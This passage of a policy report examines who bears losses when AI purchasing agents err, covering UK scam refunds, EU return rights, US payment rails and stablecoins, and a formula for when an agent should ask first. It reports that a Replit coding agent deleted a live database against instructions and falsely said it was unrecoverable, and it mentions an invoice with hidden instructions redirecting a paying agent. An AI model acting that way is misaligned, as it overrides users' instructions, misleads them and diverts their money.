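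Banks and shops would have less reason to refuse agents if providers paid for the mistakes. Some providers might then stop letting agents buy without approval, or allow it only for cheap goods. Users who want the convenience would lose out, but the restriction might be right for an agent that often gets expensive purchases wrong.

Some people at the bankers' symposium doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability. The UK has tried this on a large scale, with refunds for people tricked into sending money.

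### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Customers in the UK who send a bank transfer to a scammer can usually get their money back, even though they made the payment themselves. British regulators call this an authorized push payment scam because the customer tells the bank to "push" money to another account. Refunds used to depend partly on a voluntary code. Parliament then required the Payment Systems Regulator to introduce a compulsory scheme, which took effect on October 7, 2024.

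The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- The victim's bank must pay the refund within five business days, though it can pause the deadline in some circumstances.
- The bank that received the money must pay half of the refund.
- The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim.
- The most it has to refund is £85,000 per claim.
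- It can reject claims that the victim makes more than 13 months after the last payment to the scammer.
- It can also refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent.
- It can't deduct the excess from a vulnerable customer's refund, or use gross negligence as a reason to refuse one.

If a scammer tricks someone into sending £2,000, the victim's bank can deduct £100 and refund £1,900. It then recovers £950 from the bank that held the scammer's account.

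The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the lower limit still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims and 95% of their value.

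Most eligible victims get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 claims in the scheme's first 18 months, of which 301,500 were eligible. Banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, and closed 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care.

The figures are less impressive when they include scams outside the scheme. On that measure, Frontier Economics found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because firms kept records differently.

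Losses to scams also fell, which matters more for the incentive argument. In the scheme's first year, customers lost £73 million (about 21%) less to scams over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, than in 2023. Banks paid the same total in refunds, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs, such as fraud prevention and claims handling, rose by between £44 million and £56 million, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

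The firms with the worst records improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some did not improve. This fits the incentive argument, because a firm that receives many scam payments has the most to gain from closing criminals' accounts once it has to pay half of each refund.

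However, firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next, whatever the rules are. The scheme also applied to every firm at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. They relied partly on interviews, in which firms said the scheme had prompted or sped up better fraud checks. The scheme probably did reduce scams, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the £73 million it explains.

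The evaluation found little sign of carelessness or false claims. Firms rejected only 0.2% of cases, worth 0.5% of the money claimed, because of false reporting. Some said they suspected more false claims but couldn't prove them, and found the rule on gross negligence hard to use. The law firm A&O Shearman's blog post *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator also saw no evidence of firms leaving the market.

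These results may not apply to purchasing agents. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of UK consumers knew about the refund scheme, and a refund can't make people careless if they don't know about it. An agent provider would probably advertise its refunds, so its users would be more likely to rely on them.

Some scammers may have moved to payments outside the scheme. Frontier Economics estimates that between 2023 and 2025, annual scam losses rose from £21 million to £60 million for international transfers and from about £59 million to £153 million for transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. The cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the scheme began. A refund rule that covered only cards could similarly encourage agent providers to use other payment methods.

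### Why the scheme wouldn't cover an agent's mistake

The British scheme covers deception, not mistakes, so it does not apply when an agent buys the wrong pump from an honest shop. It also excludes what the regulator calls civil disputes, in which a customer pays a legitimate supplier but the goods are defective, never arrive or otherwise disappoint. Those customers have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

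The distinction makes sense. A scammer has no right to the money, and the bank that held the scammer's account could have looked for signs of crime. A shop that ships the pump an agent ordered has earned its payment, and closer checks by its bank wouldn't have revealed anything wrong.

Banks refunded about £1,050 per eligible claim on average, so a £100 deduction leaves most of a typical refund intact, but it would leave nothing of the refund for an $80 purchase. A scheme for agents would need a much smaller deduction, perhaps a few dollars or a percentage of the price.

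It would also need a cheaper way to decide claims. Dividing the extra costs that Frontier Economics estimated by the number of claims per year gives roughly £150 to £190 per claim. Much of that money paid for fraud prevention, so handling a claim cost less, but even a fraction of that amount would be too much for a dispute over a pair of headphones. A provider could avoid most of this expense by automatically refunding small losses whenever an order plainly broke a recorded limit.

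Firms seem to have improved their checks once they had to share the cost of failure, and that lesson still applies to agents. But under the scheme only banks and payment firms pay, not the platforms where scammers find many of their victims. A rule that made issuers pay for agents' mistakes but exempted agent providers would have the same gap.

### Fourteen days to send it back

European law already lets buyers undo many online purchases, regardless of who made a mistake. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 give consumers 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases from a business, without having to give a reason.

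Suppose a woman in Manchester asks her agent for boots in size 5, and it orders size 4. She has 14 days from delivery to tell the shop she is cancelling, and then another 14 days to send the boots back. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. She usually pays the return postage, and the shop can deduct money if she has worn the boots outdoors instead of just trying them on. If the shop never told her about the right to cancel, she can have up to a year longer to do so.

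The right would cover both a dishwasher pump that doesn't fit and 99 unwanted mugs. To use it, the user doesn't need to produce a mandate or chat history, or argue about whether the agent had authority. Most US buyers have no comparable right when they shop online, so they depend on the shop's return policy.

The exceptions include several things that people might want agents to buy:

- plane tickets, and hotel rooms or events for specific dates
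- goods made to the customer's specifications, such as an engraved watch
- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- sealed goods that the buyer can't return for health or hygiene reasons after opening them
- downloads and streaming, if the consumer agreed to immediate access and acknowledged losing the right to withdraw.

This right would therefore not help a British user whose agent booked a hotel in the wrong Paris. The exception for downloads is particularly awkward because an agent might tick the box that waives the right. The Consumer Bankers Association sees a similar gap in US disclosure laws, which leave it unclear whether giving a disclosure to a consumer's AI agent is enough, and whether the agent can give consent for the consumer.

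The EU seems likely to keep these rights for people who use agents. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let users choose when their agent must ask for confirmation. Chargeflow reports that, under the proposal, consumers wouldn't waive their rights by using an agent, even if it acted alone.

The right to withdraw is cheap to administer, since nobody has to investigate who was at fault. But the merchant loses the sale, the user pays the postage, and the agent provider pays nothing. If agents greatly increased the number of returns, merchants would bear much of the cost and providers would have little reason to reduce it. Making the provider pay for return postage after a clear mistake would spare the user that expense and give the provider some reason to prevent mistakes.

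### What the UK might change

The UK's payment rules leave a gap when a fraudster deceives an agent instead of its user. RUSI gives the example of a small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account.

The business might call the payment unauthorized. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it, and the payer can consent in advance. The bank would say the business had let the agent pay invoices. The business could reply that permission to pay a supplier doesn't include permission to follow a fraudster's instructions.

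The other possible remedy is the scam refund scheme, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers. But its definition requires someone to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software. The owner may therefore have no claim under this scheme, or under the first set of rules if the payment looks authorized. Refusing a refund because the software was deceived would be odd, since a person who fell for the same trick could claim one.

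On July 14, 2026, the UK Treasury began a consultation that could close this gap. The *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully support payments by agents. The Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The question doesn't directly mention authorized mistakes, such as boots in the wrong size, so reforms that follow it closely might help the hijacked business but not the owner of the boots.

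The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had published no response by November 16, according to Chargeflow. The government clearly wants to encourage these payments, saying the UK has "a genuine opportunity to lead the world" in them, so it may be reluctant to impose heavy costs on providers.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, also plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It published guidance in November for companies that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, borrow or invest. Some of these products may need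 its authorization. If agent providers became regulated firms, the UK could more easily make them share the cost of refunds, as it did with banks.

The scam scheme may also change. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The regulator is considering clearer guidance on how much care customers must take and on what counts as a civil dispute. It could use that guidance to settle whether a scammer who deceives an agent has also deceived the agent's user.

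### Proposals for the United States

In the United States, proposals differ mainly over whether companies or lawmakers should write the rules. The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate government action unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. For now, it favors having card networks set rules that bind everyone involved, including AI developers. The networks have set payment rules for decades and can change them faster than Congress can change a law.

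The association concludes that whoever is in the best position to manage and reduce the risks must do so. This is close to the least-cost-avoider argument, but it doesn't identify that party. A private system would also reflect the interests of the companies that wrote its rules. Visa's first rules for agent providers show this danger by making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions.

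People at the symposium also suggested a certification body for agents, which could bar uncertified ones from the major payment networks. Another idea was to copy the rules for credit report errors, so that a user could demand to see the data behind an agent's choice. That might help someone who suspected a commission had influenced the agent, but a full investigation would be too slow and expensive for most small purchases. A ban on secret commissions, modeled on a US law against kickbacks in home sales, would address the same problem more directly. Only a small minority wanted new legislation on agents' payments, but this is not a neutral sample of opinion because the association's members are banks.

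Meta has also backed an industry approach, publishing a white paper with the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards in June 2026. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), the paper applies the traditional law of agency to AI and uses mandates and restricted payment tokens to define what an agent may do. The paper is partly meant to preempt "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". Clear limits would make it easier to decide when an agent had exceeded its authority. But Meta offers its own shopping agent, so it has an obvious interest in how the industry divides the losses.

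A New York enforcement attorney took a firmer position at a banking conference in November, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This fits the incentive argument well, because the provider can test and correct the software. Such a rule would cover an agent that paid $160 when the limit was $80, but not one that stayed within the limit and chose badly.

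The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, wants the CFPB to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected, Chargeflow reports. This would remove much of the risk in giving an agent a debit card. However, Regulation E puts duties on banks, so a bank might have to pay for a mistake that only the agent's provider could have prevented, unless it could recover the money from the provider.

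Consumer advocates want to keep existing protections. In a letter to the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged lawmakers to reject requests for safe harbors, regulatory sandboxes (which relax the rules for companies testing new products) and limits on state consumer law. It argued that these would shift the cost of companies' misconduct onto the people harmed by it. It also asked the committee to watch how consumer law applies to AI agents.

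Keeping existing protections wouldn't do much for someone whose agent bought the wrong headphones, because few of them cover that mistake.

The center's letter also describes complaints from customers that banks suddenly froze or closed their accounts, sometimes after they reported fraud. Some customers received a provisional credit and then lost access to it within hours. The center partly blames automated fraud detection, not refund rules. Still, making banks pay for every mistake by an agent would give them another reason to block payments or drop customers who complained often.

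Federal officials have not committed to a solution. In June, a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, which speaks for large banks, told Congress that lawmakers and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorized to make, according to *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies not to use agents to escape blame, according to Chargeflow.

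The most promising approach would combine several of these ideas. The user would complain to the issuer, which already handles disputes. The issuer would refund any loss from a clear breach of the recorded instructions, then recover the money from the agent provider. The shop would keep its payment or take back the goods. For poor choices within the user's limits, the provider could pay the return postage, and the user would bear the remaining loss if the shop refused a return.

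Visa could introduce much of this without waiting for Congress. It already requires agent providers to stay within the cardholder's criteria and can remove those that don't. It could also require providers to reimburse the issuer for breaches, and require security from small providers that might not be able to pay. The main obstacle is commercial, because Visa wants AI companies to use its network and they might go elsewhere if they had to pay for their agents' mistakes.

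## What happens where a transaction cannot be charged back?

AI companies that dislike Visa's rules can let their agents pay in other ways. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counted four major standards for agent payments that appeared within a year, and at least two of them can move money without a card. An agent can also pay directly from the user's bank account. Most of these methods give the user less chance of getting money back than a card does.

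| Payment rail | Who can reverse a payment | On what grounds | For how long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The issuer | Fraud, missing authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes | Usually 75 to 120 days | Usually the merchant, or the issuer after a liability shift |
| Automated bank debit | The customer's bank | The customer never authorized the debit, or it broke the terms of the authorization | 60 days | The company that took the money |
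| Instant transfer | Nobody, though the sender's bank can ask for the money back | Any reason, but the recipient's bank can refuse | No second request after a refusal | The sender, or the sender's bank if a thief made the transfer |
| Wire | The sender until the bank accepts the order, then only with the banks' agreement | At the recipient's bank: unauthorized, duplicate, wrong recipient or too much | Often minutes, unless the banks agree to cancel later | Usually the sender, who also covers the banks' costs of cancelling |
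| Stablecoin payment through x402 | Only the seller, by making a new payment | Whatever the seller accepts | Whatever the seller allows | The user, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

### Bank debits, and a code for a broken limit

Gyms and utilities often collect payments through the Automated Clearing House, a US network for payments between bank accounts. The customer authorizes the company to debit her account, and the company's bank then collects each payment from her bank.

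Nacha, which writes the network's rules, used to have one return code, R10, for both unauthorized debits and many authorized debits that went wrong. Nacha's *Differentiating Unauthorized Return Reasons* explains that since April 2020 the authorized debits have had their own code, R11. It applies when the customer gave permission but the company, for example, took the wrong amount or took the money too early. The customer signs a statement, and her bank returns the debit. The company can then correct its mistake and collect the right amount without a new authorization.

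If a user authorizes an agent provider to debit her account for dog food, up to $80 a month, and the provider takes $160, her bank can use R11 to return the $160 debit. Visa has a code for charging the wrong amount, but no general code for a payment that breaks the terms of the payer's permission. R11 is the closest thing in US payments to the missing category between "authorized" and "unauthorized".

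R11 applies only when a debit breaks the authorization that the collecting company holds. If the user's $80 limit exists only in her chat with the agent, and the agent authorizes a pet shop to take $160, then a $160 debit is within the shop's authorization and R11 doesn't apply. R11 also excludes disputes about goods and services, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong dishwasher pump.

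A bank has 60 days from the debit to return it, while Regulation E gives the customer 60 days from the statement to complain. A customer can therefore complain in time but too late for her bank to return the debit, which leaves the bank with the loss.

Companies have good reason to avoid these returns. Nacha caps a company's unauthorized returns, including R11, at 0.5% of its debits, and fines for egregious violations can reach $500,000 a month (*RMAG Originator Essentials*, 2024). An agent provider whose users returned one debit in 100 as unauthorized would be at twice the cap.

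The new code also made it possible to count these mistakes, which the data before 2020 didn't distinguish from debits that nobody had authorized. Nacha's *Repurposed R11 Code Gets Put to Good Use in its First Year* (2021) reports that R11 made up 8% of all R10 and R11 returns in its first month and later averaged about 20%. A separate card code for agents' mistakes would probably make it possible to count those too.

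### Instant transfers

In an instant transfer, the customer sends the money, instead of the company pulling it from the customer's account as it does with a debit. The money arrives within seconds. The two main US systems for instant transfers are RTP, run by The Clearing House, and the Federal Reserve's FedNow.

If an RTP payment goes to the wrong person, the sender's bank can't cancel or recall it. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023) says the bank can ask for the money back for any reason. The recipient's bank normally has to answer within 10 banking days but can refuse, and the sender's bank can't ask again about the same payment. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that they may not recover money sent to a wrong account number through either instant payment system.

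Even when a payment is final, the sender's own bank may still owe her a refund. If a thief uses her login to send $900, Regulation E limits her loss, even though her bank may never recover the money. Under eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prevails wherever FedNow's rules conflict with it. But if a user gave her agent the login, the exclusion for furnished access devices will usually defeat her claim, as it does with a debit card.

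FedNow allows one pause before a payment becomes final. If the recipient's bank has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money, it can ask for more time before accepting the payment. That might stop a transfer to a suspected scammer, but it wouldn't help when an agent buys the wrong boots from an honest shop.

Even electronic transfers can carry a short right to cancel. Regulation E gives consumers 30 minutes to cancel most transfers of money abroad and get a full refund, unless the recipient has already received the money.

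### Wires

Businesses use wires for large payments, and home buyers often use them for a deposit. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs wires. The sender can cancel a wire freely until her bank accepts the order, but banks usually accept an order soon after they receive it. After that, the cancellation works only if the bank agrees to it and cancels any order it has already passed on.

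The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) allows a payment to be cancelled after the recipient's bank has accepted it only if the payment was unauthorized, duplicated an earlier one, went to somebody who wasn't owed the money, or was for more than the recipient was owed. Payment systems can't add to these grounds through their own rules.

The official comments in Justia's *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* (2018) give the example of a sender who owes $10,000 and wires $1 million by mistake. If the recipient's bank agrees to cancel the payment, it can recover the money from the recipient, though the recipient may be entitled to keep the $10,000 owed. The sender must cover the banks' losses and expenses from the cancellation, including reasonable legal fees.

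Article 4A's list includes duplicates and overpayments, which an agent could easily make, but the remedy is much weaker than a chargeback because the recipient's bank can refuse even if one of the four cases clearly applies. According to the comments, the bank might refuse because it may not know whether the sender's story is true or whether it can get the money back, and because it risks angering its own customer. The list also depends on what the recipient was owed. It doesn't cover an agent's mistake of placing two orders and paying for both, because the seller is owed both payments.

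Goodwin explains that an unauthorized wire generally binds the customer if she and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Where the bank does owe a refund, a contract can't change that duty under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-204* (2018). The customer has a year from the bank's notice of the payment to object, under the New York State Senate's *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account* (2014).

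Consumers who order wires online may have more rights than this. New York's attorney general argues that the customer's online request is a separate transfer from the wire between the banks, and that Regulation E covers the request. The banks say the request is part of the wire. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026), courts have disagreed, and a federal appeals court was still considering the question in May. A win for New York would help people whose logins were stolen more than people who gave theirs to an agent.

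In November 2026 Citibank added AI agents to its *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, which covers wires and other online transfers. The agreement cautions customers against using third-party agents at all. If a customer uses one anyway, the bank treats the agent's instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with" what the customer told the agent. The clause seems designed to avoid the duty to refund unauthorized wires by making every instruction from the agent authorized. A court might accept this when an agent overspends, but it should be more reluctant when a criminal has hijacked the agent. Where Regulation E applies, the clause can't remove the customer's rights under it.

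### Stablecoins and x402

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. x402 is a standard, started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, that lets software pay websites in stablecoins. An agent requests something from a website, such as a page of market data. The website replies with a price, the agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the website delivers the data.

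Coinbase says these payments are irreversible once executed, so the seller has to send a new payment to give a refund. It mentions escrow, in which someone holds the money until a condition is met, only as a possible future addition. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival standard from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, also leaves refunds to the seller. MPP's *Refunds* says the standard has no dedicated refund protocol.

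The lack of chargebacks hardly matters for very small purchases. KPMG's *The next era of payments* reports 161 million x402 transactions in February 2026, worth $43.6 million in total, or about 27 cents each. CryptoSlate compares x402 to cash and argues that chargebacks would be ruinous for sellers of such cheap and frequent services. A buyer who gets a useless 27-cent answer can stop using that seller, but having no chargebacks would be a serious problem for someone whose agent paid $420 for a useless plane ticket.

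Many issuers of stablecoins can freeze them, but FBT Gibbons notes that issuers usually require a government or law enforcement request, and that consumers have no standard right to demand a freeze. FBT Gibbons also says that Regulation E doesn't protect these payments at all, which is probably too strong. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open, and a federal trial court in New York held in 2023 that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Even so, a user who keeps stablecoins in a wallet that only they control may have no bank or other company to make a claim against.

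Sellers can add protection themselves. Eco, which sells stablecoin services, describes merchants that hold payments in escrow for a refund period. It also notes that a Visa or Mastercard debit card funded with stablecoins keeps the network's chargeback rights. OpenZeppelin (2026) lists a proposed escrow standard for jobs that agents do for each other. Escrow works well if software can check the result, such as whether a file arrived, but someone still has to judge things like whether a bag is leather.

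### How an agent can give up the user's rights

Shoppers usually know whether they are paying by card, but a user who tells an agent to find the lowest price may not, because the agent can choose the payment method as well as the product.

Suppose a shop charges $200 by card and $196 in stablecoins. The shop can afford the discount because it avoids card fees, and Coinbase's *x402 Whitepaper* advertises near-zero fees as a main attraction. An agent that compares only prices will choose stablecoins to save the user $4. But a card dispute could recover the $200 if the goods never arrive, so the discount is worth taking only if the chance of such a loss is below 2%. The chance is probably that low at a well-known shop, but may not be at one the user has never heard of.

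Dishonest sellers also gain the most from offering this discount, because they would face the most chargebacks. An agent that always chooses the cheapest payment method will therefore tend to give up the user's dispute rights when she is most likely to need them.

Besides cost, the order in which a seller lists its payment options can determine the rail. In x402, the seller sends a list of options and the agent picks one. Nunes (2026), a developer who tested a shop that accepted both Stripe and stablecoins, found that some buying software went through the list in order and stopped at the first option it didn't support. He put the stablecoin option first to fix this, but a seller could do the same to avoid chargebacks.

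Banks that keep agents out of customers' accounts may unintentionally add to the problem, because some agents could turn to payment systems that don't involve a bank.

The agent could instead weigh dispute rights along with the price, or tell the user what she would lose by switching. Goodwin advises providers to ask for confirmation before an agent uses a new payment rail. The message could be as short as "Save $4, but you can't dispute this payment."

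### What makes card reversal work

The comparison suggests six conditions for a reversal system that people can rely on:

- The parties are identified. An acquirer knows who its merchant is, while an x402 seller may be only a wallet address.
- Somebody can correct the ledger. Banks can post an opposite entry, but on a blockchain the recipient normally has to send the money back.
- An intermediary can advance the money. The issuer can credit the cardholder during a dispute, and the acquirer pays if the merchant can't.
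- There is a time window. It has to be long enough for the user to notice a mistake and short enough for the seller to know when the money is safe.
- The grounds are standard. RTP accepts a request for any reason, which sounds generous but gives the recipient's bank no particular reason to agree.
- Contracts bind everyone in advance. A merchant that accepts cards has already agreed to chargebacks, but the recipient of an instant transfer has made no such promise.

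The last condition probably matters most. Instant transfers have identified parties, and their banks could easily send money back, but nobody has to.

Card payments are also easier to reverse because one dollar is as good as another, so the cardholder doesn't need the same $80 back. Shares in a company are interchangeable too. A company's data is not interchangeable, though it can be copied, and a leaked secret can't be replaced at all.

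### Trades made by mistake

US stock exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which have an obvious error in the price, the number of shares or the stock's identity. A trader normally has 30 minutes to request a cancellation. In practice, exchanges usually decide based on the price. Under the rules in force in 2012, an exchange could generally cancel a trade in a $20 stock if the price was at least 10% away from a reference price, such as the last trade before the error. If the error affected more than 20 stocks, the difference had to be at least 30%.

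Exchanges adopted these thresholds after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when prices briefly collapsed. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from earlier ones. They chose the 60% figure after the event, so traders who had bought during the crash couldn't have known which purchases would stand.

The thresholds were severely tested on August 1, 2012. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending orders nonstop. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

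Because so many stocks were involved, the 30% threshold applied, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. Knight had to close its positions in the rest by selling or buying shares, and lost more than $460 million. It needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

Stock trading met all six conditions. The exchanges knew which brokers had traded, their rules bound both sides, and a clearing house guaranteed the trades. Trades also took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel them before any shares or money changed hands. Most of Knight's trades didn't qualify for cancellation because their prices weren't far enough from normal. A user whose agent buys the wrong headphones for a reasonable price is in a similar position.

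It made sense to be strict about cancelling trades, because a cancellation returns each side's shares and cash but doesn't undo what either side did next. Someone who sold shares to Knight at 9:40 might have spent the proceeds on another stock by 9:45. If the exchange cancelled the first trade, she would get her shares back but have to return money she had already spent. So it is better to prevent a bad trade early than to reverse it late, and since 2013 US exchanges have used price bands to prevent many extreme trades.

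### Data that an agent deletes

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding company. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

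Undoing a deletion is simpler than reversing a payment because no other party has a claim to keep anything. It requires a recent copy, kept for long enough, that the agent can't also delete, but it doesn't require standard grounds for a dispute or an intermediary with money. An agent with full access to a company's systems may also have access to its backups, whereas a shop can't erase the issuer's record of a card payment.

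Lemkin's case also shows why users shouldn't rely on an agent's word about whether a mistake is reversible. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, promised a refund and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The separation is more useful than the refund because it would keep an agent's experiments away from data that people depend on.

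Restoring a backup does not recover changes made after the backup was taken. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its main database. Several of the company's backup methods turned out not to be working. GitLab recovered from a copy that was about six hours old, but lost the changes made since then. It estimated that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The site was also down for many hours.

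Restoring a database doesn't undo what happened outside it, either. If an agent deletes a shop's list of cancelled orders and the warehouse ships 300 of them before anyone notices, restoring the list won't bring back the parcels.

### Messages and disclosures

A message is very hard to undo once somebody has read it. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays sending an email by up to 30 seconds. Microsoft Outlook can recall some messages, but generally only within the same organization, and the recipient may already have read or copied them.

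Suppose a user asks an agent to return a $60 knee brace, and the agent attaches her full medical file to explain why the brace doesn't fit. The shop can refund the $60 and delete the file, but it can't make an employee who read the file forget her diagnosis, and she can't check whether anyone kept a copy.

The six conditions help very little when the mistake is disclosing information, because there is no ledger to correct. Even if the recipient is known and has signed a confidentiality agreement, the agreement can only limit what she does with the information and provide compensation if she breaks it.

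A US court procedure shows how far such limits can go. If a lawyer accidentally sends the other side a document protected by legal privilege, federal rules let the lawyer demand it back. The other side must promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and can't use it while the court decides any dispute about it. If the mistake meets the rules' conditions, the client keeps the legal right to confidentiality, but the opposing lawyers still know what they read.

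A larger leak can cost far more than a chargeback, and no payment can make the leaked information confidential again. In February 2022 a British defense official emailed a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. The government learned of the leak in August 2023 and obtained a court order that kept it secret for almost two years. It also set up a secret relocation program to move people out of danger, which it expected to cost about £850 million.

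Some disclosures are much easier to repair because the secret can be replaced. If an agent reveals a card number or a password, the issuer can send a new card or the user can change the password, which makes the old one useless. A medical history or home address is harder to replace.

Even an ordinary purchase reveals personal information. If an agent buys a pregnancy test from the wrong shop, a refund returns the money, but the shop still knows that somebody at that address wanted one.

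## How far should reversibility decide what an agent may do alone?

A good starting point is to let an AI agent act alone when its mistakes are reversible and make it ask first when they aren't. For example, an agent might make an $80 purchase alone because the shop can refund it, but ask before sharing a medical file because nobody can unread it. This rule leaves out how likely a mistake is, how much trouble it takes to reverse, and who pays for the reversal.

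### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule takes the first two into account. The agent should ask the user before it acts if

p × [L(1 − r) + d] > c

where:

- p is the chance that the action is a mistake
- L is the loss if nobody reverses the mistake
- r is the share of that loss the user gets back, on average
- d is the cost of the trouble of getting it back
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time.

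The left side is the user's expected loss if the agent goes ahead without asking.

Suppose an agent is about to buy $80 headphones, and there is a 2% chance that they are the wrong ones. Asking the user takes a minute of their time, worth $0.50 at $30 an hour. If the agent pays by card, the user can expect to recover 90% of the price after $10 worth of trouble. The expected loss is 0.02 × ($8 + $10) = $0.36, so the agent should buy them without asking. If it pays in stablecoins and the seller gives no refunds, the share the user can recover, r, is zero. The cost of trying to recover it, d, is also zero, because the user has no reason to try. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $80 = $1.60, so the agent should ask.

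With these figures, an agent could spend up to $150 by card without asking, but only $25 through a payment method with no refunds. The error rate matters just as much. If the chance of a mistake is above 2.8%, the agent should ask about the headphones even when paying by card. The best agents in simulated shops miss a suitable product far more often than that, although those tests are stricter than most shoppers would be.

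The 90% figure is also optimistic. It depends on the shop accepting returns or the user having grounds for a dispute, and she usually has no grounds if the agent simply chose badly. If she can expect to recover less than about 81% of the price, the agent should ask her first.

The formula needs a correction for cheap purchases. If recovering $6 for a cable would take $10 worth of effort, a sensible user would write off the $6. The loss from a mistake is therefore never more than L.

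Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used similar reasoning in 1999 for a program that looked for possible appointments in people's emails. The program scheduled an appointment, asked first or did nothing, depending on how likely the user was to want one.

Asking sometimes costs much more than $0.50. Suppose the price of the headphones goes back up to $100 tonight, and there is a 10% chance that the user won't answer in time. That adds $2 to the cost of asking, for a total of $2.50, so the agent should buy the headphones even if it can't get a refund. Dishonest sellers can use a fake countdown clock to make waiting look expensive, so an agent should judge the urgency from the product's past prices, not the seller's claims.

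### A refund moves the loss

The $0.36 covers only the user's expected loss. Suppose a mistaken purchase also costs $25 for shipping and restocking, and the shop and the banks spend $20 handling the dispute. With the user's $10 of trouble, each mistake costs $55, so the expected cost is 2% of that, or $1.10. This is more than twice the cost of asking, so the agent should ask after all. The total excludes the $80 because a refund only moves it from the shop to the user.

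In this example, a chargeback mostly moves the loss rather than undoing it. The user feels protected and has no reason to care about the other $45, and neither does an agent provider that wants to spare its customers unnecessary questions. If the provider had to pay the $45, its expected cost would be $0.90 per purchase, and asking the user would become the cheaper choice.

If the user returns the headphones without a dispute, the $20 no longer applies and the expected cost falls to $0.70. The agent should still ask, but if it made half as many mistakes, the expected cost would be $0.35 and it could go ahead without asking.

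### How much does the user really get back?

A user gets her money back only if she notices the mistake in time, decides to pursue it, and can show that she deserves a refund. Suppose she notices 90% of mistakes before the deadline, pursues 70% of those, and succeeds with 80% of her claims. On average, she recovers about half the price of a mistaken purchase. Including the trouble of making claims, her expected loss on the headphones is $0.92, so the agent should ask, even though she wins most of her claims.

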